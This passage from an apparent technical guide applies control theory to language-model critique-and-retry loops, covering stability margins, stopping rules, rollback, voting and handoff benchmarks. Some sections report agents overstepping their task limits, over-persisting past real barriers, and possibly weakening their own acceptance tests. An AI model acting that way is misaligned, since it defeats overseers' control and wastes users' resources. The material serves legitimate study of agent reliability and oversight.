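Åström's point applies most directly to critique loops that learn from their own verdicts. In the earlier example, where 990 of 1,000 outputs were correct, the critic flagged 108 outputs and was wrong about 99 of them. If the loop made its instructions stricter after every flagged output, the instructions would mostly adapt to the critic's mistakes. A designer could limit how strict the instructions may become, or allow changes only after an external check has confirmed enough real errors.

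### Stability margins

A stability margin is how far the real plant can differ from its description before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers state a separate margin for each kind of difference. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise, and the delay margin is how much extra delay the loop can tolerate.

In the word-count example, the limit on the gain k is 2. A loop with k = 0.5 has a gain margin of 4, and one with k = 1.5 has a margin of 1.33. If the critic falls one draft behind, the limit drops to 1. The loop with k = 0.5 still has a margin of 2, but the loop with k = 1.5 becomes unstable. A delay can therefore destabilize a loop whose margin looked adequate when the designer considered only gain.

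Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, also showed in the 1940s that when feedback suppresses disturbances in one range of frequencies, it amplifies them in another. Bode's integral adds up, over all frequencies, the logarithm of the ratio between the disturbance in the output with feedback and the disturbance without it. If the plant is stable on its own, the total is zero and suppression and amplification balance, but if it is unstable, amplification outweighs suppression.

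The result holds for linear loops that don't change over time and whose plants respond with enough lag. The word-count loop meets these conditions. Suppose k = 1 and another program appends a reference list to the document before each count. If the list becomes 10 words longer and stays that way, the reviser removes the excess in one round. If the list instead alternates between 10 words longer and 10 words shorter than usual, each correction arrives just as the list changes back, and the document misses its target by 20 words every round, compared with 10 if the reviser made no corrections. At k = 0.5 it misses by 13 words, but a lasting change takes several rounds to correct.

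Bode's integral is a good reason to measure several types of error after tuning a loop against one of them, even though it doesn't apply to a loop that rewrites arguments or code, because such a loop is not linear.

### What two rates leave out

The correction rate c and the corruption rate γ can change even if nobody edits the loop's code.

A provider can update the model, which may change the accuracy of first drafts, both rates, and the share of errors the critic catches. The mix of tasks can shift, and Reitich's forecasts became much less accurate when it did. The prompt gets longer as attempts accumulate. Tools change too, and if a test runner starts cutting off long error messages, the reviser gets less information.

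The loop can also change itself. An agent may rewrite its plan, add a rule to its memory, switch tools, or relax the condition it is working toward. Rates measured before such a change may not apply to the changed loop.

These changes can reinforce each other. A few failed attempts lengthen the history, a longer history can lower c, and a lower c leads to more failed attempts. A table of corrected and corrupted answers from short runs would not show this.

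### Treating model error as a bounded disturbance

Theory for loops that contain language models is young, and Nosrati and colleagues describe the field as fragmented. One approach is to treat a model's mistakes as an outside disturbance. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) does this by writing the model's choice as the ideal choice plus an error. The survey mainly covers systems in which a language model chooses targets or limits for a conventional controller that runs a robot, vehicle or network.

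The property they want is input-to-state stability. A loop has this property if the effect of its starting error fades, and the size of the largest disturbance limits whatever error remains. In the word-count example, suppose the reviser misses each requested change by at most D words. After n rounds, the error is at most

|1 − k|ⁿ × (starting error) + D/(1 − |1 − k|).

With k = 0.5 and D = 15, the error eventually stays within 30 words. But if the reviser occasionally deletes a 600-word section, D is at least 600 and the bound rises to at least 1,200 words, which is useless for a 1,000-word document.

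Du and Chan need three assumptions:

- The loop would be input-to-state stable if the model always made the ideal choice.
- The model's error rarely exceeds a known size.
- The controller responds to a small change in its settings with a proportionately small change in its action.

An engineer can often establish the first and third for a conventional controller, but nobody has established the second for language models in general. Du and Chan acknowledge this and call their result "a design template, not a theorem". They note that a model can be confident when it is wrong, so its own probabilities don't supply the missing limit.

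A critique-and-retry loop is further from the template because it has no conventional controller under the model. The reviser itself must then meet the smoothness requirement, and Du and Chan point out that language models lack this kind of guarantee. Deleting "not" from a review comment barely changes the prompt but can reverse the revision.

A limit that holds only with high probability in each round is also less likely to hold throughout a long run. If each round has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit, a run of 50 rounds has about a 39% chance of exceeding it at least once.

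Du and Chan suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a limit on error. Its standard guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones, so it could fail if the model or mix of tasks changes. Another option is to have an outside program enforce a limit, such as rejecting any revision that deletes more than fifty words, though limiting changes in meaning is much harder.

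### Agents that alter their own controller

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyze agents that change how they control a system while controlling it. They define five levels of authority. At the lowest, the agent follows a fixed rule. The next four levels add, in order, the power to update its memory and settings, choose among strategies and tools, rearrange its workflow, and revise its goals.

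Each of these powers can be safe on its own and still cause trouble in combination. Eslami and Yu therefore give the loop a shared stability budget. Start with the rate at which the error would shrink if the agent changed nothing about its setup. Then subtract a penalty for each of the following:

- how fast the agent adapts its settings
- how fast it changes its goals
- the total delay from reasoning and tool calls
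- how often it switches strategies, and how much harm a switch can do
- how often it rearranges its workflow, and how much harm that can do

If the remainder is positive, their theorem says that the loop is stable.

Suppose the error would shrink at a rate of 0.30 per hour, adaptation costs 0.10 and delay costs 0.08. That leaves 0.12. If a change of strategy can multiply the error by 1.5, its cost is ln 1.5 divided by the average number of hours between changes. The agent must then wait an average of more than 3.4 hours between changes. If it adapts twice as fast, only 0.02 remains and the minimum wait rises to about 20 hours. (These numbers are invented.)

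The theorem assumes that we can find a measure of total error that shrinks under every fixed setup, and that we can bound all the penalties. Eslami and Yu say that these bounds may be hard to verify for language models, and they don't model misread instructions. Their condition is deliberately conservative, so a loop that fails it may still be stable.

The full theorem also makes two incompatible assumptions. Its error measure includes the distance of the agent's settings and goals from their resting values, yet the theorem requires the whole measure to shrink while the settings and goals stay frozen, which leaves part of the measure with no way to shrink. The argument works if the measure covers only the plant and the agent's memory, as in the paper's simpler theorem about adaptation and switching. But it then doesn't guarantee where the goals end up, so an agent could weaken its own acceptance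 test and still settle down.

Eslami and Yu's practical suggestion doesn't depend on the theorem. They would have the model only propose changes to its setup, and have ordinary code accept or reject them according to fixed limits. For a coding loop, that code could permit one change of strategy per twenty tasks and reject all edits to the acceptance test.

### A margin for correction and corruption

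In a critique-and-retry loop, a designer can measure a more modest margin, the distance from the break-even point. By the earlier condition, a round helps if γ is below c(1 − p)/p, where p is the share of answers that are right before the round. At p = 95% and c = 0.30, the limit is

0.30 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.0158.

If the measured γ is 0.010, it can rise by a factor of 1.58 before the round stops helping. Equivalently, c can fall by the same factor, from 0.30 to 0.19. The margin is smaller for improvement in the first drafts, because with γ and c unchanged, the round starts to do harm once p passes 96.8%.

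The effects of changes in the two rates multiply. A fall in c to 0.24 or a rise in γ to 0.013 would not exceed the margin alone, but together they amount to a factor of 1.25 × 1.3 = 1.63, which does, so the round lowers accuracy.

A factor of 1.58 is also hard to confirm. Among 500 answers that were right at first, a loop would break about 5 at the measured rate and 8 at the break-even rate, a difference that could easily be chance. To find the number of right answers needed, write γ₀ for the break-even rate and γ₁ for the rate the designer hopes to confirm. The usual approximation is

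n ≈ [1.645√(γ₀(1 − γ₀)) + 0.842√(γ₁(1 − γ₁))]² / (γ₀ − γ₁)².

The constants are set for a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the loop safe when it is exactly at break-even, and an 80% chance of confirming it is safe if its true rate is γ₁. With a break-even rate of 0.0158 and a γ₁ of 0.010, n is about 2,500. The loop would break about 25 of these answers at γ₁ and 39 at the break-even rate.

This calculation treats c as known. But a sample with 2,500 right answers would have only about 130 wrong ones, which would leave c between roughly 0.22 and 0.38. At c = 0.22, the margin shrinks to 1.16. Testing directly whether corrections outnumber breakages is safer, and takes about 5,000 tasks at the same levels of confidence. Over those tasks, the loop would correct about 75 answers and break about 48.

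Comparing two versions of a loop takes even more data. To show that an update raised γ from 0.010 to 0.0158, a designer needs about 4,700 right answers for each version if the samples are separate. Testing both versions on the same answers can reduce this number if they tend to break the same ones.

### A robustness test plan

Each test below changes one condition and repeats the paired audit on the complete loop. The seeded tests cover only the critic, but a fault can also get past the reviser or the rule that connects the two.

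| Test | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults | Insert real past mistakes at the first round and at later ones | Faults survive, or take more rounds to fix |
| Correct work | Submit verified outputs, including unusual ones | The loop changes right outputs to wrong ones |
| Longer context | Run the same tasks after short and long histories | c falls or γ rises with length |
| Different model | Revise stored drafts, then have the new model write its own | The margin shrinks on either set |
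| Different task mix | Increase the share of the hardest and newest types of task | The overall margin hides a type that gets worse |

Having the old and new models revise the same stored drafts isolates the difference in how they revise. The test also needs fresh drafts from the new model, because it may make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that the critic is less likely to catch.

Testers can also add faults to the criticism. They might insert a single false comment and check whether the loop recovers, then make 5% of all comments false and check whether the damage levels off. The loop needs a way to recover, such as tests it can run. Otherwise, the result will only show that it follows instructions.

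Some test runs should last much longer than normal ones. In Rohrs and colleagues' simulations, the output looked settled while a gain inside the controller drifted toward instability. The counterparts of that gain in a language-model loop are the length of its memory, its current instructions and its acceptance threshold, so the log should record these as well as the outputs. Stronger disturbances can make a slow drift show up sooner.

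After testing each change alone, the team should test the likely combinations. The figures below are invented. The last row scales c and γ by the same factors as the longer history did under the old model.

| Condition | Right at first | c | γ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 30% | 1.0% | 1.58 |
| Longer history | 95% | 27% | 1.3% | 1.09 |
| New model | 97% | 25% | 0.6% | 1.29 |
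| Harder tasks | 80% | 20% | 3.0% | 1.67 |
| New model and longer history | 97% | 22.5% | 0.78% | 0.89 |

The loop passes every test that changes only one thing, but it lowers accuracy when a test combines the new model with a longer history. The margin is largest on the harder tasks, even though γ is highest there, because more first drafts need correcting.

The team should repeat the tests after every update to the model, prompts or tools, and on a regular schedule if the provider can change the model without notice. Running thousands of tasks each time may cost too much, but a smaller test can catch large failures. For example, a team could keep 300 verified right answers and raise an alarm if the loop changes eight or more of them to wrong ones. If γ is still 1%, the test raises a false alarm about 1% of the time. If γ has risen to 5%, the test detects the rise about 98% of the time.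 But it would miss a rise to the break-even rate of 1.58% about nine times in ten, so a loop with a margin this small still needs the full audit after a major update.

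## Deciding when to stop, restore an earlier version or hand over

Even a well-tested loop can stop on a wrong answer or continue long after it has stopped making progress. A designer has to decide what ends the loop and which version it returns. The loop also has to detect obstacles that require a person.

### What each stopping rule can detect

| Stop when | What this establishes | How it can mislead |
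|---|---|---|
| An external check passes | The output meets the tested conditions | Errors outside the tests survive |
| The critic's score stops changing | Revisions no longer move the score | The score can settle at a bad level |
| Answers repeat | The reviser has nothing new to offer | A wrong answer can repeat too |
| The budget ends | The money or time has run out | It carries no information about quality |
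| The next round's expected gain is below its cost | More work isn't worth paying for | The estimate of the gain can be wrong |

Wu and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5 revise abstracts until the text settled, suggest stopping a writing loop once successive versions barely differ and their length is stable. This avoids running rounds that change nothing, but a text can also stop changing because the reviser fails to fix its errors. Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are right, and the reviser returns 95% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones unchanged. The loop then stops on 57 right drafts and 20 wrong ones, so 26% of the drafts it stops on are wrong.

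Accuracy across a whole batch can also stop moving at a level below that of the first drafts, as the earlier audits showed.

### When another round is worth its cost

Suppose a passing patch is worth $2 and a round costs $0.10. Another round then pays if it has more than a 5% chance of producing a pass. That chance falls with each failure, because failures are evidence that the problem is hard. Take the earlier example in which half the errors have an 80% chance of being fixed in any round and the other half have none:

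| Failed rounds so far | Chance that the next round succeeds | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $0.80 |
| 1 | 13% | $0.27 |
| 2 | 3% | $0.06 |
| 3 | 0.6% | $0.01 |

The loop should stop after two failed rounds, or after three if a round cost only $0.02. Looking one round ahead is enough here because the chance that another round will succeed falls with each failure.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, solve a more general version. Write x for the best score so far, between 0 and 1, β for the value of raising the score from 0 to 1, and a for the cost of a round. The value of having score x after k rounds is

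V_k(x) = max{βx, −a + E[V_{k+1}(x′)]}.

The first term is the payoff from stopping now. The second is the average value of the new score x′, assuming the loop keeps making the best choice afterwards, minus the cost of another round. The loop stops when the first term is at least as large as the second.

Hammar and colleagues fitted this model to data from three small commercial language models, which each revised code for 50 tasks over ten rounds. A test suite scored every version for correctness, speed and memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily. The gain from a round also shrank as the score rose, so the best policy is to stop once the score reaches a threshold. They report that their policies were more cost-efficient than earlier stopping rules.

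Their loop keeps the best version, so another round can never make the result worse by the loop's own score, and cost is the only reason to stop. The model that predicts the next score uses only the current one. A program that has failed five times gets the same forecast as one that has failed once if their current scores are equal, yet in the table above, another round was not worth its cost after two failures. A designer could fix this by adding the number of rounds without improvement as an input to the model.

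### CyberCorrect, line by line

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, combine several stopping rules with rollback, which means discarding a revision and restoring an earlier version. Their critic, the "error detector", gives each answer an error type, a location and a severity from 0 to 1. Severity is a weighted sum of three signals: disagreement among five sampled solutions (40%), the model's lowest stated confidence in any step (35%), and whether any step fails a check of its logic (25%). In their example, three of five samples agree, the lowest confidence is 35 out of 100 and one step fails the check, so severity is

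0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.64.

The published algorithm then runs as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, the detector examines it, and the loop stores it in a buffer.
2. A controller turns the error's type, severity and location into a repair instruction. If severity is above 0.7, it tells the model to regenerate everything from the faulty step onward. Otherwise it asks for a minimal edit.
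3. The model revises the answer, and the detector examines the new version.
4. If severity has changed by less than 0.05, the loop returns the new version as "converged".
5. From the second round on, if the final answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, the loop returns the buffered version with the lowest severity.
6. If severity has risen by more than 0.1, the loop restores the previous version and its severity.
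7. The loop stores the result in the buffer and goes back to step 2, for at most three rounds.
8. After the third round, it returns the latest version.

Some invented severities show how steps 4 and 6 work in practice:

| Severity before | Severity after | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.06 | Returns the new version as converged |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | Returns the new version as converged |
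| 0.64 | 0.10 | Revises again |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | Keeps the worse version and revises it |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | Restores the previous version |

Step 4 tests only the change in severity, not its level, so it treats the first two rows the same, although one answer is probably right and the other probably wrong. In the third row, the loop has probably just fixed the answer, but Step 4 counts the large improvement as a sign that the loop hasn't converged, so the loop revises the answer again and risks breaking it. The program that Wu, Liu and Shu ran may have had another way to stop, because they describe the 0.64 example as converging in one round.

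Rollback is also incomplete. Step 6 restores the text and its severity but not the error's type or location, so the next instruction can direct the model to a fault that existed only in the discarded version. Step 8 also does not use the buffer. If severity runs 0.40, 0.20, 0.29, 0.38, no single rise is large enough to trigger a rollback, and the loop can return the 0.38 version even though the 0.20 version is still in the buffer.

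A better version would stop as soon as severity is low enough and treat a stable high severity as a sign that it is stuck. It would restore the whole diagnosis along with the text, and choose from the buffer at the end.

### How good the results are

Wu, Liu and Shu tested the system with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks. "Overshoot" is the share of tasks in which severity rose by more than 0.1 in some round.

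| Method | Accuracy | Overshoot | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 58.4% | – | 1.0 |
| Naive retry ("please reconsider") | 61.2% | 22.7% | not reported |
| Majority vote over five answers | 67.5% | – | 5.0 |
| Self-Refine | 70.3% | 18.3% | 3.8 |
| Chain-of-Verification, the best baseline | 73.6% | 13.9% | 6.2 |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 14.7 |

Removing rollback lowered accuracy to 77.1% and raised overshoot to 15.6%. Removing the convergence judge, which decides when to stop, lowered accuracy to 76.7% and raised overshoot to 17.5%. These drops in accuracy amount to about 12 and 14 tasks. Removing the error detector lowered accuracy the most, to 72.4%, so better diagnosis seems to matter more than better stopping.

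The overshoot figures are hard to interpret. They depend on the detector's severity ratings, so they miss revisions that break a right answer without raising severity and include harmless revisions that raise it. These ratings correlated reasonably well with human ones (0.71), but the disagreement signal, as defined, doesn't involve the current draft. If the loop draws new samples each round, one changed vote moves severity by 0.08, which exceeds the convergence tolerance.

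The reported share of tasks with at least one overshoot nearly doubles without rollback, to 15.6%, even though rollback acts only after a first overshoot and so shouldn't affect that share. The most likely explanation is that the count uses the severities left after rollback, so rollback lowers the figure by definition. If so, 15.6% is the fairer figure to compare with the baselines, and it is slightly worse than Chain-of-Verification's 13.9%.

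The accuracy gain is more convincing, but it has limits. GPT-4 generated the benchmark from templates, mostly with one planted error per task, and the errors are all of the three types the detector looks for. On two public benchmarks, the lead over Chain-of-Verification shrank from 6.2 points to 3.2. Wu, Liu and Shu also ran CyberCorrect with Claude 3.5, but they report no Claude baseline, so those scores don't show how much the method helped. Both models are several generations old. CyberCorrect also made almost three times as many calls as voting, so that comparison is uneven. A reduced version that used only the disagreement signal and at most two rounds got 77.9% with 7.3 calls, which may be the most useful result in the paper.

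CyberCorrect's rollback is closer to the undo command in a text editor than to windup protection. Wu, Liu and Shu call rollback "directly analogous" to windup protection, but windup comes from a stored sum of past errors, which CyberCorrect does not keep. They do say that they use control theory as a design vocabulary and offer no proof of stability.

### Keeping the last version or the best one

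Returning the last version is simplest, but a later round can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Keeping the best-scored version avoids this if the score is reliable. For example, if an external check scores each program, the loop keeps one that passes even if a later revision breaks it.

A loop that also uses a noisy score to decide when to stop can accept a version that scored well by chance. Suppose a judge's scores are normally distributed around the true quality with a standard deviation of one point, and the loop stops once a version scores 8 out of 10. If ten versions all deserve a 7, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them scores 8 or more. Scoring that version again before accepting it catches most of these errors.

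A score can also be precise and still pick the wrong version, because it averages over things that matter separately. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. Two of its candidates had nearly the same global score:

| Candidate | Global score | Change in the score for boreal forest |
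|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

Selecting by best overall score would have kept the aggressive candidate, which gained 0.0007 but badly damaged predictions for boreal forest. A separate monitoring program, which compared the candidates region by region with the help of a model judge, rejected it and kept the gentler one. In other runs, the monitor sent the agent back to work when it tried to stop early. One of those runs still ended with the original model. Srinivasan and Paragiri present the fire-model case as one clean example and don't estimate how often such cases occur.

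A coding loop can apply the same idea by comparing individual test results as well as the total. A revision that fixes three failing tests but breaks two passing ones has a higher score, but those two may cover behavior that users depend on. The reviser may need to produce a broken version before reaching a good one, so the strict comparison matters most for the version the loop finally returns.

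### Drawing new answers and voting

A loop can also use its compute budget to generate independent answers and return the most common one. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes/no question right, a majority of nine answers is right 73% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, this falls to 27%. Voting therefore improves accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is right and reduces it on the others.

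*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared voting with seven other methods, matching the total number of tokens generated. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics sets. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the other method was reliably worse, though only two of these results passed a strict correction for multiple comparisons. All ten involved the model inspecting its own output. With the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

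Mirzaei also took the same eight answers and either chose the most common one or asked the model to pick the best. With the smallest model, choosing the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two sets. With the largest, it scored only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher, which could be chance. So bigger models were better at choosing among their answers, but rewriting them was still a poor use of tokens.

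Reflexion normally retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model tested judged every answer right, so the loop never ran a second round, and the output did not show this. A designer should log how often a loop revises, because a loop that never revises may look efficient and accurate.

These are small models, but similar evidence exists for models trained to reason at length. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that voting beat repeated revision on 30 competition problems. A plain "Please re-answer" also worked better there than asking the model to address the flaws it had found.

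Other experiments favor sequential methods. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to halt. It scored 90.0% on the AIME 2024 competition problems with 79.5% fewer tokens than a vote over 20 answers, which scored 90.6%. On a harder competition set, it beat the vote by 11.7 points with nearly the same compute. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that chains that continue a model's earlier analysis beat parallel voting at equal budgets when more certain answers get more weight. Both methods add a measure of certainty that a plain retry loop lacks. It seems that unaided self-criticism usually loses to voting, but that a sequential loop with a good signal for when to stop can win.

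Voting also needs a stopping rule, since easy questions don't need eight answers. *BARS* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) stops sampling early if one answer is far enough ahead, takes a vote when the budget ends, or declines to answer if the budget looks too small to settle the question. On school mathematics it took 22.3% fewer samples than always drawing eight, but it declined 18.8% of the questions. Somebody still has to answer those, so a fair comparison must include that work.

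Voting also requires a program that can tell whether two answers are the same. Two good patches rarely have identical text, so for code it makes more sense to sample several patches and run the tests on each. Revision is most useful for long work with specific feedback, where starting over would discard a lot of correct work.

### Obstacles that need a person

No amount of revising or sampling will help if a coding agent isn't allowed to edit the file it has to fix. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark, ImpasseBench, to test whether agents recognize such situations. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and changed the computer environment in twelve ways:

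- Six barriers, such as a read-only file system, make the repair impossible without outside help.
- Three faults block testing but allow useful edits.
- Two faults are temporary and clear on retry.
- In one condition, the reported bug doesn't exist.

The mix matters because an agent would fail on the temporary faults if it gave up at the first error, and on the barriers if it never gave up.

For each lasting fault, written rules define when an agent has seen enough to know it is stuck. For a missing software package, for example, the agent must have seen both a failed import and a failed attempt to install it. For a lost connection to the test machine, it must have seen three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two. Stopping before this point, or before retrying a temporary fault, counts as premature handoff. Continuing to issue commands after this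 point, when only outside help can remove the barrier, counts as over-persistence.

Each run had a limit of 80 steps. With the six barriers, 98.6% of runs reached sufficient evidence, on average by about step 7.5. The agents then made about 39 more tool calls, and a third of the runs reached the step limit. In a second set of runs, the agents also had a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it.

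| Model | Calls after sufficient evidence, no handoff tool | Runs that hit the limit, no tool | Runs that hit the limit, with tool | Runs handed over, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
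| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

Coding skill doesn't explain the pattern. The weakest coder, Qwen3-Coder 30B, rarely hit the limit because it usually ended by reporting that it couldn't verify its work. All the agents could do this without the handoff tool. The improvement therefore came from the tool and its instructions together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

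Some agents also overstepped the limits of their task. This happened in 3.8% of the barrier runs without the tool, always after the evidence was sufficient, partly because most agents reached that point within the first tenth of their budget. Among runs with sufficient evidence, the tool cut the share that overstepped from 3.9% to 0.7%, so giving an agent an acceptable way to stop seems to improve safety as well as save money.

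The tool caused some premature handoffs. In ten runs with a temporary fault, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over an empty patch when another retry would have worked. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

For Qwen3-Coder 30B, which seldom used the tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor outside the model. When tool outputs matched a known pattern, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, the monitor sent the agent a reminder to review what work was still possible. On 102 new tasks, accepted handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. The share of repairs finished after a script removed the obstacle rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Performance on tasks without obstacles barely changed.

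A handoff also has to be useful to the person who receives it. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 74.1% of the agents' reports as sufficient to act on. Nearly all the reports named the obstacle and the help needed, but more than a third gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done and tested. (Terra rated its own reports highest, although the reports carried no model names.)

### Telling a stuck run from a slow one

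Most failures have no obstacle as clear as a locked file, so designers often look for repeated errors. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 60 coding tasks in *TokenEconomizer*. They compared the first error line of each failed command, ignoring details like numbers and file paths. Nine of the 10 failed runs repeated an error, but so did 36 of the 50 successful ones. A rule that stopped at the first repeat would have ended 45 runs, 80% of which eventually succeeded.

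Their failure-loop guard therefore has a model judge review a summary of recent actions when the agent repeats itself, makes frequent errors or exceeds its length budget. That budget is 1.25 times the 90th percentile length of earlier successful runs in the same repository. The first time the judge is confident that the agent is stuck, the guard prompts the agent to try a different approach. If the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the guard ends the run. It can end a run without the judge's agreement only at 2.5 times the length budget, and only if heavy re-editing, many errors and repeated errors all occur together. If 90% of successful runs took at most 40 turns, for example, length alone would trigger a review after 50 turns, and a forced stop would be possible at 125.

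Used alone, the guard cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The share of tasks solved rose by 1.5 percentage points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus. These savings are modest, and the guard relied on the benchmark's grader, which a working team wouldn't have, to identify successful runs. The length budget could also shrink over time. A run that the guard stops can't become a long success, so the recorded successes would get shorter, and so would the budgets based on them. Letting a random sample of flagged runs continue would show whether this is happening.

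### Fresh checkers and a frozen specification

A loop without a ready-made test for the new behavior can still check its work against a fixed description of the goal. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) used this method to change a program of about 718,000 lines so that an AI request keeps running after the user closes its window. The agent wrote a specification, then audited it against the existing code in 14 separate sessions, making about 85 corrections. Abenhaïm then froze the specification, and the agent wrote the code. In 17 more sessions, a fresh copy of the agent compared the code with the specification and fixed the mismatches. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430.

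The code audits led to these numbers of corrections, in order:

10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0.

Abenhaïm's rule was to stop after two audits in a row with no findings. A rule that stopped once an audit found fewer than three defects would have ended the process at the fifth audit, before 62 further corrections. Some of those corrections may have repaired damage from earlier ones, but the code was still unfinished at the fifth audit.

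Two clean audits are good evidence only if each audit has a fair chance of finding the remaining defects. Suppose each audit has a 30% chance of finding any given defect. With five defects left, the chance of two clean audits in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. With one left, it is 49%, and if the only one left is a defect the model can't recognize, it is 100%. All the sessions used the same model, so clearing the history between them doesn't remove shared blind spots. The code audits also couldn't reveal a mistake in the specification, which Abenhaïm froze after a single clean audit.

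The program's existing tests still passed, and no bugs appeared in about thirty later sessions of use, though that is too few to rule out a bug in nearly one session in ten. This is a single case with no comparison, and Abenhaïm's company sells the agent, but the published logs make the process unusually easy to inspect.

### Retries that multiply

Loops often contain other loops. For example, an outer program might run an agent on a task up to three times, the agent might try each step up to three times, and each tool might try each call up to three times. If a call can't succeed, the tool makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts. *Retry amplification*, from the documentation of the monitoring tool Pulse, uses the same figure as a warning. An engineer writing for DZone describes a real case in which one failed request became eighteen attempts because three layers of software each retried on their own.

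Retries at several layers multiply the number of calls most when retrying is useless. If a call fails at random 10% of the time, allowing three tries per call adds only about 11% to the number of calls, but if the service is down, every layer uses all its tries. tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent whose parallel calls hit a usage limit and whose retries then used up the rest of its allowance.

Extra attempts also give a faulty critic more chances to accept a wrong output. If a critic has a 5% chance of accepting each wrong output, independently each time, the chance that it accepts at least one is 14% after three wrong attempts and 75% after 27.

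IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* traces the growth to layers that treat each retry in isolation. Waiting longer between tries doesn't solve this, so one layer should control the retry budget. grokdatum's *Pattern*, an engineering wiki page, recommends retrying only at one layer, usually the outermost, or passing down a counter that every layer reduces. The counter suits agents better, because retrying only at the outermost layer could restart an hour's work over one dropped connection. With a counter, a tool can retry a call right away, but the retry counts toward the budget that all layers share.

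### A stopping policy with named final states

Macedo recommends that every loop end in a named state, and that an error or an exhausted budget never count as success. Of the fifty published designs in Macedo's survey, 74% have named final states. The policy below is for a coding loop with a test suite. It uses Macedo's five states and adds a sixth, "unverified", for the ImpasseBench cases in which an agent can finish the work but not test it.

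| Final state | Condition | What the loop returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do | The original passes every test, including one for the reported fault | The original |
| Success | A revision passes every test | That revision |
| Unverified | The edits are complete, but an obstacle prevents a test from running | The best version and the missing test |
| Blocked | Only outside help can make further edits possible | The best version and a request for help |
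| Stalled | The same failure survives a change of approach | The best version and the failed approaches |
| Exhausted | The budget ends, or another round isn't worth its cost | The best version and the remaining failures |

The "best version" is the one that passes the most tests without breaking any that passed at the start or in an earlier version the loop kept. If a revision breaks one of those tests, the loop restores the earlier files, test results and diagnosis together. At the first repeated failure, the loop starts a fresh attempt with a filtered summary, and at the second it stops. The outer program limits the loop to six revisions and twenty tool retries, and no other layer sets its own limits.

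Here is how the policy would handle an invented task with 20 tests:

| Revision | Tests passed | What happened | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | Six tests fail | Revise |
| 1 | 17 | Three fixed, none broken | Keep |
| 2 | 18 | Two fixed, one broken | Restore revision 1 |
| 3 | 17 | Same failure as after revision 1 | Start afresh with a summary |
| 4 | 19 | Two fixed, none broken | Keep |

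The last test needs a database that rejects the agent's login, and one retry fails the same way. Two revisions remain in the budget, but no change to the code would let the agent log in. The code for that test may already be right, so the loop ends as "unverified" and returns revision 4. Its report lists the 19 passing tests, the changes in revisions 1 and 4, the rejected login, and the access the agent needs. Once somebody grants that access, the loop can run the missing test before revising anything.

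## Using the loop to oversee an agent that can respond to its critic

A coding loop can discard a bad revision because the faulty version hasn't affected anyone yet. An agent that books flights or edits a live database affects other people while it works, so a critic that judges only the finished result may catch a mistake too late. The critic has to watch the run and decide at each step whether to interrupt.

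### How often agents fix their own errors

An interruption is wasted if the agent was about to correct itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do so. The researchers marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. For each error, they recorded the step where it began, the step where the agent visibly noticed it, and the step where it was gone, along with the evidence that would count as a recovery. In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed two steps after the mistake began and was back on the airline's site three steps later.

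Two language models annotated the runs independently. Three researchers then checked every annotation and reread the whole run when the models disagreed. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have influenced their own.

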